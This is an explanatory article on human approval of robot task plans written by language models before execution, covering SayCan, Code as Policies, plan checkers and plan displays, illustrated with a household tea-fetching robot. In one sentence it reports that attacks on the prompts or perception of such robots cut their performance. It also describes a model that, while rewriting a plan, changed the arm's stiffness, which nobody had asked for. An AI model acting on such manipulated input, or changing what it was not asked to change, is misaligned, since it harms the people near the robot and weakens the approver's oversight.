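# Human approval of robot task plans before execution begins

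## Robot task plans and the approval step

Some robots now act on plans written by a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. A person makes a request in ordinary words, the model turns it into a series of steps called a task plan, and other software carries out the steps with the robot's arms, wheels or legs. The plan can be a list, a short program, or text that a learned controller reads. In every form, it specifies actions such as "pick up the mug" but not the joint angles needed to perform them.

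In the systems covered here, the software produces a plan, then waits for a person to accept, edit or reject it. The robot stays still during this wait, which is called the approval gate. Such a gate is far from standard. *SHRIMP* (2026), a paper on refining robot task plans, notes that language-model planners typically give users no interface for reviewing or changing the model's output. Other systems use an automated check before execution. *HMCF* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a multi-robot framework in which each robot has its own language model to check whether that robot can carry out its share of the work, and human intervention is optional.

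As a running example, suppose someone sitting at a kitchen table asks a household robot for a hot drink. A mug of tea is ready on the counter. The language model writes a four-step plan: find the mug, pick it up, go to the table, and put it down. The person reads the plan, sees nothing wrong, and approves it.

### From the request to the motors

Several layers of software sit between the request and the robot's motors, and each adds detail that the layer above lacks.

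| Layer | In the kitchen | What produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Bring me a hot drink" | A person |
| Task plan | Find the mug, pick it up, go to the table, put it down | A language model |
| Skill | "Pick up the mug", run on one particular mug | A hand-written controller or a learned policy |
| Motion control | Positions and forces for every joint, many times a second | Low-level control software |

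The approval gate comes between the task plan and the first skill. Up to that point, the system has produced only text, which a person can read in a few seconds. The robot begins executing skills only after the person has answered.

*ADM-Planner* (2026), a planning system for robots with a mobile base and an arm, shows how the upper layers work in practice. Each time the system needs a plan, it sends the language model a structured query containing the goal and its completion condition, the robot's position, the outcome of the current skill, any object in the gripper, the task rules, the available skills, relevant records from memory, and a short summary of items already dealt with. The model must answer from a fixed menu of skills, such as navigate, approach, grasp, deliver and verify, and cannot issue commands to the motors. Separate controllers plan the path, avoid collisions and manage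 the grip.

Hong et al. (2026), in *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs*, draw the same line explicitly. Their language model may name objects and set the parameters of a skill within fixed bounds. It may not specify a pose (the position and orientation of the robot or its hand), a joint configuration, a waypoint or a trajectory. They present this as an auditable boundary between probabilistic language and geometry. An approver can easily read a plan written from a short menu and can learn what each item means, but never sees the geometry, which determines whether the tea spills.

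Before a robot can carry out a plan, the words of the plan have to be tied to particular objects and places, such as "the mug" to one object on the counter and "put it down" to a spot on the table. Roboticists call this grounding, and it can happen in stages. In the laboratory robot described in *Representation Handoffs for OpenArm-Based Laboratory Mobile Manipulation* (2026), the planner starts from a list of objects that the robot has already detected, so its plan can refer to a particular one. Software then checks the plan against the registered skills and the types of argument each skill takes, and allows one attempt at repair if something fails to match. The system waits until just before each skill runs to update its picture of the scene, fill in the parameters specific to that object and target, and check them against safety limits. In a system like this, a person who approved the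 plan right after the planner produced it would be approving "pick up the mug" before the software had settled the details of the pick.

### Reading a plan and watching a robot

A person can also oversee a robot while it moves, with a hand near the stop button. They can then respond to events that no plan mentions, such as a slip or a stray cat, but they need constant attention and fast reactions. A person approving a plan has only a forecast to judge, but can take as long as they like to review it, before anything has gone wrong.

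The main reason to have a person approve a robot's plan before execution is that the robot issues commands too fast for anyone to review each one. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid robot that unloads and reloads a dishwasher in a continuous four-minute run of 61 actions. That is roughly one action every four seconds, which an observer could follow. But one layer of the system issues joint targets 200 times a second, and the layer below it issues motor commands 1,000 times a second. Nobody can review the resulting 48,000 sets of joint targets and 240,000 sets of motor commands one by one, before or during the run. A list of the 61 actions would take a minute or two to read, if the system wrote one. Helix 02 is not built around such a list. Its top layer passes goals down as latents, which are arrays of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader.

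Watching the robot as it works is still useful, because a person can stop it if it heads for the wrong room. But if its fingers close too loosely around a full mug, the person has perhaps half a second to act, and a sensible design would not depend on someone reacting that fast.

Distance is another reason to review a plan before execution. On December 8 and 10, 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove on Mars along a route that Anthropic's model Claude had planned. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* points out that a signal takes about twenty minutes to reach the rover, so engineers could not supervise the drive live and any check had to happen beforehand. According to Gizmodo's *NASA Let AI Drive a Rover on Mars—and It Somehow Survived*, they made minor fixes to the plan and sent it once they were satisfied. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes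 First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* reports that the team also ran the drive commands through a virtual replica of the rover and verified over 500,000 telemetry variables to make sure the commands suited its flight software. The rover covered 210 meters on the first day and 246 on the second.

A Mars team can spend hours on a drive of a few hundred meters. In a kitchen, such a wait is a drawback, and commercial development is moving toward fewer pauses. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents Google's planning model for robots, which hands the movement itself to a vision-language-action policy (VLA), a learned model that turns camera images and text directly into robot motions. The planning model works out the next step while the VLA acts, and Hansen and Xu count the absence of "stop-and-think" pauses among its advantages. An approval step would add such a pause, and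 it would be longer because a human has to consider the plan.

In another approach, illustrated by the same family of models, the model decides when to involve a person. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, with the system correcting itself when a step fails. Google has added a benchmark that measures, among other things, whether the planning model asks for human intervention when it is uncertain. If the model's uncertainty estimate is wrong, it may reach for the wrong mug without asking anyone. An approval step that always halts the robot does not depend on the model detecting its own mistake.

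### Older forms of the same idea

The approval step is much older than language models. The usual reference is *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology report on how people and computers could share control of remotely operated underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms. The report set out a scale of ten levels of automation, from the human doing everything to the computer acting without consulting anyone. The approval step corresponds to level five, where the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level six, the computer goes ahead unless the human stops it in time. If the operator is distracted, the robot therefore does nothing at level five but starts moving at level six.

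Around the same time, the same laboratory built an experimental manipulator that operators programmed by pushbutton. To have it take a nut off a bolt and drop it in a box, the operator entered a string of commands, moving the arm to record positions along the way, and then pressed a button to execute the string. The operator could take back control by pulling on the control stick or pressing stop. A human decided when to execute the plan, but had also written each line and knew what it was for. Someone who approves a language model's plan did not write it and may be the first person to consider its steps, so approval requires more of them.

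The vocabulary for this kind of approval comes from aviation. By the early 1990s, specialists in cockpit automation were using the term "management by consent" for automation that pursues a goal on its own but needs the pilot's agreement before each new phase of flight or certain critical procedures. The Airbus A320 was an early example because it would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until a pilot enabled it. Under the alternative, "management by exception", the automation proceeds unless the pilot objects. Even then, advocates of management by consent held that the pilot's consent must be informed, and they worried that it would become perfunctory.

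*Automation Management Strategies* surveyed 206 airline pilots about management by consent, management by exception, and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred management by consent, most often because it left them in control. Their preference shifted toward management by exception when time pressure or workload was high, or when the task was less critical. These are stated preferences, so they don't show how well pilots judge what they consent to. They do suggest that people at home are likely to lose patience with approving plans for less critical tasks, such as fetching tea, even though that task becomes more critical when the tea is near a child.

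In the aviation version, the pilot consents to each phase separately, with the aircraft's current situation in view. The robotic version has often left this out. A person who approves a whole task plan consents once, at the start, to steps that may run minutes later, after the kitchen has changed.

### Who approves

The person who approves a plan is most often the one who gave the instruction, and in a home that is usually the only practical choice. The requester is the best judge of what the instruction meant, and will notice faster than anyone else if the plan sends the robot to the desk when they are at the kitchen table, or has it fetch yesterday's cold coffee. The requester is also well placed to notice some kinds of tampering. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which attackers manipulated the prompts or perception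 of robots run by language models, and cut the robots' performance by 19 to 30%. If such an attack shows in the plan, an honest requester has every reason to refuse it.

A supervisor may know things that the requester does not. In a care home, a nurse may know that the resident who asked for tea has trouble swallowing, or that another robot is about to use the same corridor. If the resident approved the plan instead, neither problem would be caught. However, a supervisor's approval does not guarantee a second opinion, because the supervisor may also be the requester. *HAMMR* (Shanmugasundaram and Mäkitalo, 2026) requires approval before any motion and makes execution automatic afterwards, but the factory supervisor it describes as the approver also issues the commands.

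When the person who requests a task also approves the plan, the approval step protects that person from a robot that has misread the request, but it does not protect third parties from a requester who intends harm. Suppose a person in a kitchen asks the robot to set a full mug at the edge of the table, within reach of a toddler, and means for the child to pull it down. The language model may produce an accurate plan, which the requester then approves because it matches what they wanted. Approval also gives third parties little protection from a careless request, since a person who failed to think of the toddler when speaking may well fail again when reading the plan.

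Closing that gap requires an independent reviewer, someone with separate interests who can refuse the task itself even when the plan is faithful to it. Researchers have studied this kind of refusal less than the quality of plans. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts* notes that very little work addresses whether a robot should carry out a requested task at all. But an outside reviewer does not know what the speaker had in mind, such as which mug, and so can miss misreadings that the requester would catch immediately. Few households will keep a reviewer on call for routine tasks such as making tea. Where the possible harm to others is serious, it seems better to require approval from both the requester and an independent reviewer.

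Whoever approves the plan approves four short lines of text, and the value of that approval depends on how those lines relate to what the robot then does. "Put it down" describes both a gentle placement in the middle of the table and a hard landing on the rim that spills the tea, which leaves open how far an approved plan fixes the robot's motions. The plan may also change after approval. *ADM-Planner* commits the robot to only one skill at a time, and each new query to the language model starts from the state the last skill left. If the mug has gone from the counter and the model writes a new step to take another from the dishwasher, it is unclear whether the approval of the first plan covers that step.

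## What SayCan and Code as Policies give a person to approve

A complete four-step list for the mug of tea, ready before the robot moves, is only one form a plan can take. Two Google projects from 2022 started lines of work that robot researchers still follow, and neither produces such a list. SayCan, presented in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022), picks one skill at a time from a fixed set. In *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), the language model writes a program, which then runs on the robot. Neither project included an approval gate, and anyone adding one would have to work out what it could display.

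### SayCan picks one skill at a time

SayCan ran on a wheeled robot with one arm in an office kitchen. The robot had a fixed set of skills, such as finding a sponge, picking up an apple or putting down a can. Each skill had a short text description, a controller to carry it out, and an affordance score, which estimated how likely the skill was to succeed from the robot's current state. For picking things up, the score came from a function that took the camera image as input. Ahn and colleagues trained that function by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

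A language model that answers freely may propose things the robot cannot do, such as vacuuming up a spill when it has no vacuum cleaner. SayCan therefore doesn't let the model write the next step. The software takes each skill description and has the model score how probable that text is as the next line of the answer. It multiplies this language score by the affordance score and picks the skill with the largest product:

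π = argmax p(c | s, ℓ) × p(ℓ | i)

Here ℓ is the text description of skill π, i is the instruction, s is the current state, and c is the event that the skill succeeds. The product rests on the assumption that a skill that succeeds advances the task with a probability equal to its language score, and that a skill that fails does not advance it. The calculation does not include harm, so a grasp that misses and a grasp that spills hot tea over the counter both count as no progress. An approver therefore cannot infer from a high score that a failure would be harmless.

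Algorithm 1 in the paper applies the rule in a loop:

1. The language model scores every skill description, given the instruction and the steps already taken.
2. The software computes every skill's affordance score from the robot's current state.
3. The software multiplies the two scores for each skill and selects the largest product.
4. The robot executes that skill, which leaves the robot and the kitchen in a new state.
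5. The software adds the skill's description to the text in front of the language model and starts again, until the option "done" wins.

Suppose the robot is standing by the kitchen door when someone at the table asks for a hot drink, and it has only five options. In the table below, the affordance scores of 1.0 for putting something down and 0.1 for "done" are SayCan's settings. The other numbers are invented.

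| Option | Step 1: language | Step 1: affordance | Step 1: product | Step 2: language | Step 2: affordance | Step 2: product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the mug | 0.40 | 0.97 | **0.388** | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Pick up the mug | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.023 | 0.85 | 0.80 | **0.680** |
| Go to the table | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.078 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.068 |
| Put down the mug | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.040 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.030 |
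| Done | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.002 |

At step 1, the language model scores "pick up the mug" slightly higher than "find the mug", but the robot cannot see a mug from the door, so picking it up has a very low affordance score and SayCan selects "find the mug". The robot drives to the counter. At step 2, the mug is in view and picking it up becomes feasible. The score for "find the mug" drops to zero because SayCan rules out a skill that the robot has just completed.

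Now suppose someone has taken the mug in the meantime. The affordance score for picking it up stays at 0.05, and its product falls to 0.043. "Go to the table" now has the largest product, at 0.068, so the robot would go to the table with an empty gripper. Nobody could have read that step in advance, because the software had not yet computed the scores that produced it.

### What a gate in SayCan could show

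Ahn and colleagues describe SayCan's output as an interpretable plan expressed in language. That fits the finished sequence, but the sequence isn't complete until the robot has carried it out. Before the robot moves, there is only an instruction, a list of possible skills, and the skill chosen for the first step.

The natural place for an approval gate is between selecting a skill and executing it. Like the airline pilot, the person would then approve each step as it came up, first "find the mug" and then, once the robot had driven there, "pick up the mug". But the first step reveals very little about the plan, because nearly every fetching task in SayCan's examples starts by finding or picking up an object, and the destination comes later. If the robot has misunderstood where the tea should go, the person finds out when it is already holding a full mug. Rejecting the step at that point leaves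 the robot holding hot tea without an instruction for what to do next.

Approving one step at a time also hides omissions. On SayCan's longest tasks, most failures happened because the language model ended the plan too early, for example after bringing one of two requested objects. Someone who saw the whole plan could notice the missing object before the robot set off, but someone approving single steps could notice it only when the model proposed "done" too soon.

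One variant of SayCan gives the approver more to read at the start. Ahn and colleagues had the language model write a sentence of explanation before scoring any skills. When someone asked for a fruit-flavoured drink without caffeine, the model wrote that the robot would bring the lime soda. The approver can read this sentence before the robot moves and see how the model interpreted the request, which is much of what the requester needs to check. The software keeps the sentence in the text that the model uses for scoring, so it influences the later choices but does not bind them. The robot could still select a different can if that choice scored higher.

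### The cost of writing the whole list first

SayCan's language model could easily produce a full list of steps. Its prompt contained 17 example tasks, each with a numbered list of skills ending in "done" or an equivalent, and the model could continue that pattern to the end. The language score depends only on the instruction and the earlier steps, so the software could compute scores for a whole sequence while the robot stood still.

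The affordance scores are an obstacle to planning every step in advance, because scoring "pick up the mug" properly at step 2 requires the camera image from the counter, where the robot has not been yet. A designer could leave these scores out, but the plans were worse when Ahn and colleagues tested two versions without them on 101 instructions. Human raters judged whether each plan could achieve its instruction. SayCan's plans passed 84% of the time, compared with 74% when the language model wrote plans freely and software matched each step to the most similar skill, and 67% when the system used language scores alone. The difference was largest on 11 instructions for which the right steps depended on where the robot was and what it already held. SayCan passed 64% of these, while the other two versions passed 36% and 18%, respectively.

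Another option is to predict the states that the robot has not reached. This requires a model of what the camera will show after each skill, and errors accumulate over the plan. If each predicted choice had an independent 95% chance of matching the one the robot would make on arrival, every choice would match in 81% of four-step plans and 63% of nine-step plans. SayCan's developers built a simple text-based simulator that supplied affordance scores for tuning the prompt, but they had to give it the correct sequence of skills first, so it could not have previewed a new task.

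A designer who wants the full list of steps before the robot moves has to accept a worse list, or one that is partly a prediction. Even SayCan's step-by-step method gets feedback only from the affordance scores at the current step, which may not show that a skill has failed. Inner Monologue, a follow-up, aimed to fix this.

### Code as Policies writes a program

A list of skills also describes movements coarsely. To carry out "move the can a bit to the right", a SayCan-style planner needs a skill for moving things a bit to the right. A program can instead look up the can's position, add ten centimetres and send the gripper there. Liang and colleagues tested this advantage on 51 questions about picking out objects and positions from coordinates. A language model got 98% right when it answered by writing code and 58% when it reasoned step by step in words.

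Code as Policies uses the term "language model program" for code that a language model writes and the system runs. The model receives a few example instructions with matching code, along with the names of functions it may use, then writes code for the new instruction. For the mug, a program in this style might look as follows.

```python
# bring me the mug of tea
goto_loc("counter")
while not is_obj_visible("mug"):
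    step_along_counter(0.2)
mug = parse_obj("the mug with tea in it")
pick_obj(mug)
goto_loc("kitchen table")
place_at_pos(get_obj_pos("placemat") + [0, 0.1, 0])
```

The robot drives to the counter and moves along it 20 centimetres at a time until it sees a mug. It works out which mug has tea in it, picks that one up, drives to the table, and puts the mug down 10 centimetres from the centre of the placemat.

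Unlike SayCan, Code as Policies has a complete text to display before the robot moves, and that text contains more than a list of skills would. A reader who knows some Python can see the destination, the distances, and that the loop has no limit. If there is no mug on the counter, nothing in this code stops the robot from trying to move along it forever. Some details, such as direction, are harder to judge. The last line moves the target along the second axis, but whether that means left, right or toward the edge depends on a convention set elsewhere. In Liang and colleagues' examples, moving right means a positive second coordinate for a mobile robot and a positive first coordinate for objects on a table.

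### What the program leaves unsettled

The displayed code calls a function, `step_along_counter`, that does not exist yet. Liang and colleagues encourage the model to write code like this. Software then parses the program into a syntax tree, finds any undefined functions, and has the language model write each one. It repeats this process on the new functions until none are left undefined. On a set of 37 robotics coding problems, their best model solved 95% when it could split the work this way and 81% when it wrote everything at one level.

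This gap is the easiest one to close before approval. The system needs only the program's text to write the missing functions, so it can write them all while the robot waits and show them to the person. The person then has more to read. If they read only the top level, they are trusting that `step_along_counter` keeps the robot clear of the cupboard doors.

Perception results can't be written into the plan in advance, because `is_obj_visible` and `get_obj_pos` return whatever the object detector finds when the robot calls them. Those results determine how many times the loop runs and where the mug ends up. If someone moves the placemat to the far end of the table after approval, the same approved line sends the mug there. Liang and colleagues attribute many of their real-world failures to inaccurate detections, and report that one detector found blocks more reliably when they were called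 "square" than when they were called "block". Their tabletop system could not reliably keep track of two objects with the same name, which would be a problem on any counter with two plain mugs.

The call to `parse_obj` starts a second language model program, though it looks like another perception call. When the robot reaches that line, the system gives the language model the names of the available objects and the phrase "the mug with tea in it". The model writes a few new lines of code, which the software runs to get an object name. In one of the paper's examples, the phrase is "the left most block", and the new code compares the blocks' positions and returns the name of the leftmost one. That call sits inside a loop, so the system queries the model again on every pass. The new code may also call undefined functions, which the model then writes during the task.

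A person who approved the mug program would therefore approve a phrase without ever seeing the code that interprets it. That code would probably be a guess, because the functions that Liang and colleagues gave their kitchen robot report names, positions and visibility, but not what a container holds. With a blue mug and a white mug on the counter, the model would have to choose from the names alone. If both mugs were in view at the start, the system could run `parse_obj` before asking for approval and display "blue mug" for the person to correct. In this program it can't, because the robot has to reach the counter first.

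### The safety check before the program runs

Liang and colleagues' software checks each program before running it. The code must contain no import statements, no special variables beginning with two underscores (which can give access to Python's internals), and no calls to `exec` or `eval`, two functions that run text as code. If the code passes, the software runs it and lets it call the robot's functions.

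These rules mainly protect the computer, for example by making it harder for a generated program to load a library that deletes files. They do not check what the robot will do, so a program can pass even if it puts the mug down half over the edge of the table, sets a speed ten times too high, or contains a loop that never ends. A language model also writes the code that `parse_obj` produces during the task, so that code should go through the same check, but by then the person has already approved the plan.

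Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes every instruction is feasible, and they write that "we cannot tell if a response will be correct a priori". That is a good reason to have a person read the program. But the person can judge only what the text specifies, and someone reading this program at the kitchen table cannot tell which mug the robot will pick up.

### Programs written in turns

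Work from 2026 suggests that general-purpose models now usually control robots by writing code, though planners with a fixed menu of skills, such as *ADM-Planner*, remain in use. The model now often writes further programs after seeing the results of the first. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn control on seven simulated tasks with 12 models. In single-turn control, the model writes one program and the robot runs it to the end. In multi-turn control, the model then receives the program's printed output and error messages and writes another program, which starts from wherever the last one left the scene. Most models succeeded more often with several turns.

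Approving the first program covers only the first turn, so the pauses between turns are natural places to ask for approval again. The *CaP-X* system lets a person give feedback there. Models working without images often added print statements to their programs to show the detector's estimate of where an object was, and an approver could read the same output.

In *Make Code as Policy Great Again*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring how much fixing the whole plan in advance reduces success. They gave two models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, ready-made tools that each carry out a complete motion, such as picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. In one condition, the model inspected the scene, tried dry runs, and wrote a single program that called the tools and branched on their results. The program then ran without the model. In the other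 condition, the model chose one tool call, saw what happened, and chose again. Across five simulated tasks, including pouring, folding clothes and stacking blocks, the programs written in advance succeeded in 12 of 50 attempts, compared with 28 of 50 when the model chose one call at a time.

Both conditions used the same tools, so the difference in scores comes from when the model made its decisions. Much of that difference came from one task, swapping blocks, but without it the weaker condition still scored only 11 out of 40, against 19 for the other. No person approved anything in this experiment, but a system that asks for approval once, on a complete program, would have to work in the weaker condition.

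Some evidence suggests that a program fixed in advance can perform well. Fu and colleagues had seven members of their own team, all experienced robot programmers, write single programs for the *CaP-X* tasks, and these succeeded 88.5% of the time on average. But the programmers had tested and debugged their code on the tasks until it worked. A household robot that writes a new program for each request can't do this unless it can test each program in an accurate simulation of the home.

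The better-performing condition is close to SayCan's loop, with tools written as code in place of trained skills. Approving it step by step would be less tiresome than one might expect, because each tool covers so much. With the tools, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 3.5 motion calls per attempt and GPT-6 Astra averaged 5.6, whereas both made more than 20 when they had to direct the fingertips themselves. Four to six approvals, each for a motion lasting around a minute, may be acceptable for an unfamiliar or risky job, though probably not for a routine one like making tea. Ge and colleagues also froze the tools before the evaluation, so a specialist could review the code once beforehand, and the person in the kitchen would only have to judge whether the model had chosen the right object and destination.

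*CodeActionBench* (2026) tested nine setups in which a model writes and revises its own robot programs. Their success rates on 25 simulated tasks ranged from 2.7% to 73.3%. A person approving programs from the weaker setups would need to reject most first attempts or expect many revisions.

### Four forms of plan compared

A behaviour tree, another form of plan, arranges actions and conditions in branches. As the robot works, a controller rechecks the conditions to decide which action to run. If the mug slips out of the gripper, the condition "holding the mug" becomes false and the controller returns to the branch for picking it up. The approver can read that recovery step in advance. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that act through code, describes Code-BT, which converts generated programs into behaviour trees.

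A formal specification describes what must be true and leaves the method to other software. In the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the specification lists a goal and what each action requires and changes, and a solver searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The system can show that sequence to a person as an ordinary list. Signal temporal logic states limits on measured quantities over time, such as a maximum tilt for the mug until it reaches the table. Fu, Yu and colleagues cite work in which such structured forms made plans more reliable. These forms are also the hardest for an untrained person to read, so a household approver would need a translation, which could be wrong.

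All four forms describe the task in discrete symbols, while the robot moves continuously through a world that does not always behave as predicted. In *Beyond NL2Code*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) identify this mismatch as the central difficulty in controlling robots through code. The table assumes the system has written out each plan in full before the approval gate.

| Form of plan | In the kitchen | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
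|---|---|---|---|
| Skill list | Find the mug, pick it up, go to the table, put it down | Which skills run, in what order, and when the task ends | Which mug, where on the table, how the robot moves, and what happens if a skill fails |
| Program | Move along the counter in 20 cm steps until a mug is visible, then pick it up | The order of calls, the conditions for loops and branches, and any numbers written in the code | What the detector finds, how often a loop runs, and the result of any language model call during the task |
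| Behaviour tree | If the robot is holding the mug, go to the table; if not, pick it up | The permitted actions, the conditions for each, and the fallbacks | Which branches run, how often, and whether the robot judges the conditions correctly |
| Formal specification | The mug ends up on the table and never tilts more than 10 degrees | The required result and the limits along the way | The steps and motions, until a solver or controller finds them, and whether the sensors measure the right things |

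## How plans are checked and shown before approval

The person approving a robot's plan may not see it exactly as the language model wrote it. Software may first check the plan and repair apparent errors. It must then show the plan in a form the person can judge, such as a list of steps, a simulation, or a virtual arm drawn over a real kitchen. The person approves the plan as displayed, so both the repairs and the type of display affect what the approval covers.

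### Checks on the steps

Some checks work only on the plan's text. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) has a language model go through a plan one step at a time, look at the neighbouring steps, and decide whether to keep the step, remove it, move it or insert a missing one. To guide the model, it supplies terms from a translation of the request into linear temporal logic, a notation for stating what must eventually happen and what must always hold.

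One example is a faulty eight-step plan for making tea. The plan pours the tea twice, with sugar and stirring in between, and never puts any tea in the cup beforehand. The checker removes the second pouring and adds a tea bag before the first. It leaves the sugar in because sugar isn't an error in the plan, and only the person approving the plan knows whether they want it.

Grigorev and colleagues tested the method on household plans written by small language models, comparing each plan with a reference version. With Anthropic's Claude as the checker, ordering errors fell from 16.48 to 9.47 per plan and extra steps fell from 9.14 to 8.32, but missing steps only fell from 10.28 to 10.17. The ordering count is harsh because it compares the two plans position by position, so one missing step near the start can make every later step count as an error. The planners were also far weaker than current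 models, so these totals are a poor guide to how many mistakes a person would face today. A weak checker can make plans worse. When a model with one billion parameters did the checking, missing steps rose to 11.18 per plan, presumably because it deleted steps that the task needed.

In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues use two models to check and correct a plan. The judge model flags steps to remove and steps that are missing, giving a reason for each, and the planner model rewrites the plan. They tested the system on 1,408 hand-annotated actions from household tasks. With Google's Gemini 2.5 in both roles, it found 89% of the errors, compared with 22% for a rule-based checker, and 99% of its flags were correct.

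In 96.5% of cases, the plan passed the judge within three rounds. Passing meant that the judge raised no further objections, but the plan could still be wrong. The judges tended to miss errors that depended on distant steps, such as picking up an object long before using it. They also sometimes flagged a legitimate second use of the same object. For example, a robot might have to put down a mug of tea to clear a space on the table, then pick it up again. A judge could flag the second pick-up as a duplicate and have it deleted, which would leave the tea on the wrong surface.

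### Checks on the geometry

Other checks require the locations of objects. *SHRIMP* describes a system for two robot arms mounted at a table. A camera locates the objects, and OpenAI's GPT 5.1 writes a plan from a set of high-level and low-level steps. The high-level steps are "pick", "pour" and "pick and place", and each expands into low-level steps such as moving the gripper to a given pose, closing it, tilting the object or waiting. In one participant's plan for setting a table, picking up a cup and placing it elsewhere took eight low-level steps, six of which had their own coordinates.

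Three checks follow, each with its own repair:

1. The software calculates where the gripper and the object should be at each step. If the gripper would be too far away to grasp the object, it replaces the planned pose with one from the object tracker.
2. If the two grippers would come too close together, it inserts a motion that retracts an arm.
3. If an arm or the object it holds would hit something on the way, it raises the path.

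Each of these repairs can involve a choice the person might care about, even if it sounds harmless. A higher path keeps the mug clear of the fruit bowl, but the tea would fall further if it spilled. Replacing the grasp pose could matter more. If the model names the white mug but gives the blue mug's position, the repair keeps the name and changes the position to match. If the name was the mistake, the robot will now reliably fetch the wrong mug.

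### When repairs have to come before the display

An approval generally covers repairs like these only if the person sees the plan after the software has made them. Otherwise, the robot follows a path the person did not approve. A designer could instead ask the person to approve a limit in advance, such as allowing the software to raise the path by up to ten centimetres, or to approve the plan again whenever a repair changes it.

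Some repairs to a plan don't need human approval. *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* (Merlo, Lagomarsino and Ajoudani, 2025) describes software that automatically fixes the structure of the plan file, for instance when the language model leaves an element unclosed. Nobody needs to approve such a fix if it only makes the file readable, but a repair that changes anything the robot will do needs approval.

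StellarEdge AI's *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) describes the strictest version of this order. The software makes every adjustment to a motion before drawing the preview, and once the reviewer accepts, it replays that exact trajectory without replanning. Auriga's reviewer is the AI model doing the task, and the tests ran in simulation, but the same order would suit a human approver.

*SHRIMP* also repairs the plan before the person runs it on the real arms, but the person may not see the repair because the display can leave out that level of detail. One version of the interface showed only the high-level steps, with the arm and object for each. A participant using that version had a plan for clearing the table in which the right arm puts a cup in a box. Partway through that step, the low-level plan moves the left arm out of the way. The high-level step mentions only the right arm, so the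 text would not have warned someone standing beside the left arm that it was about to move.

Repairing a plan silently before displaying it also hides evidence of planning errors. A mismatch between the named mug and its position suggests that the planner made a mistake, and a cautious approver would want to know that. Marking the changed lines would keep this evidence visible with little extra work.

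### What each display shows

The table compares five ways of showing the plan to fetch the tea. Systems can combine them, and some add other information, such as the risk labels in HAMMR.

| Display | What the person can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| List of steps | Where the tea is going, and whether a step is missing | The path, the grip and, if two mugs look alike, which one |
| Code | Distances, loops and conditions, for someone who reads code | What the camera will report when the code runs |
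| Behaviour tree | What the robot will try if the mug slips | Where the arm will pass, and whether the robot will notice the slip |
| Simulation | The arm's path, and whether the mug lands on the table or tips off the rim | Anything missing from the simulated kitchen, such as an untracked glass or the tea itself |
| Augmented-reality preview | Where the arm will pass in relation to the real shelf and the people nearby | Grip force, and how the mug will respond to being held |

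A list of steps can describe two different motions in the same words. This can happen in the system built by Merlo and colleagues, which turns a video of a person doing a task into a behaviour tree containing numerical positions. For the display, software converts each position into three labels: the nearest named point on the other object; whether the held object is above, touching or below that point; and how far the held object has turned, rounded to the nearest 45 degrees. A cup set on a plate might appear as "plate center, touching, turning 90°".

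Most people can read such a label, but hardly anyone could read the matrix of numbers behind it. With this rounding, though, a full mug that tilts by 20 degrees on its way to the table would appear not to tilt. The word "above" is also ambiguous, because an approver would see it for any height more than one centimetre over the named point, regardless of how the robot will set that height. A position taken from the video keeps its original height when the robot runs the plan, but if the language model has written or changed the label, the software converts "above" into exactly 15 centimetres.

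The labels do expose some serious errors that a careful reader could catch before the robot moves. In a pouring task, the video analysis wrongly placed the spout of a jug below the rim of the glass, and the display showed "below". When the researchers ran that plan uncorrected, the jug hit the glass. In a cleaning task, wrong height labels made the robot lift a sponge off a tray and then press it down with more than 60 newtons of force, roughly the weight of a six-kilogram object.

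### Correcting a plan in words

In the same system, a person who dislikes the plan says what to change, and a language model rewrites the tree. The person reads the new version and then asks for more changes, goes back to the previous version, or sends the new one to the robot. When a researcher asked that the jug not touch the glass, the model changed "below" to "above", and the robot poured without a collision.

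In a study by Merlo and colleagues, ten people, four of whom had never programmed a robot, extended a plan for wiping part of a tray so that it covered the whole surface. They needed 2.4 requests each on average. Of the 24 requests, four produced results they rated as only partly satisfactory and three produced results they rated as unsatisfactory. They recovered by restoring the earlier version and rephrasing the request, and all ten ended up with a plan that cleaned the tray.

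This is encouraging, but everyone knew what a clean tray required, and a missed corner does no harm. The trees were also simple sequences without condition checks, so the study didn't test how well people handle trees with recovery branches.

A separate test shows why the person has to read the plan again after each correction. The researchers gave the model 20 requests to pour more or less water, and judged 17 of the changes satisfactory. When asked to "leave a little less space in the glass", the model reduced the pouring angles, which would leave more space. When asked to stop before the glass got too full, it only slowed the movement that tilts the jug back afterwards. The model can also make changes nobody requested. When a user explained that the task was to clean a tray with a sponge, it corrected the heights and also set the arm to a lower stiffness. The stiffness change was sensible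 and followed the researchers' general instructions, but someone who checked only the line they had complained about would miss it.

### Seeing and editing the full plan in SHRIMP

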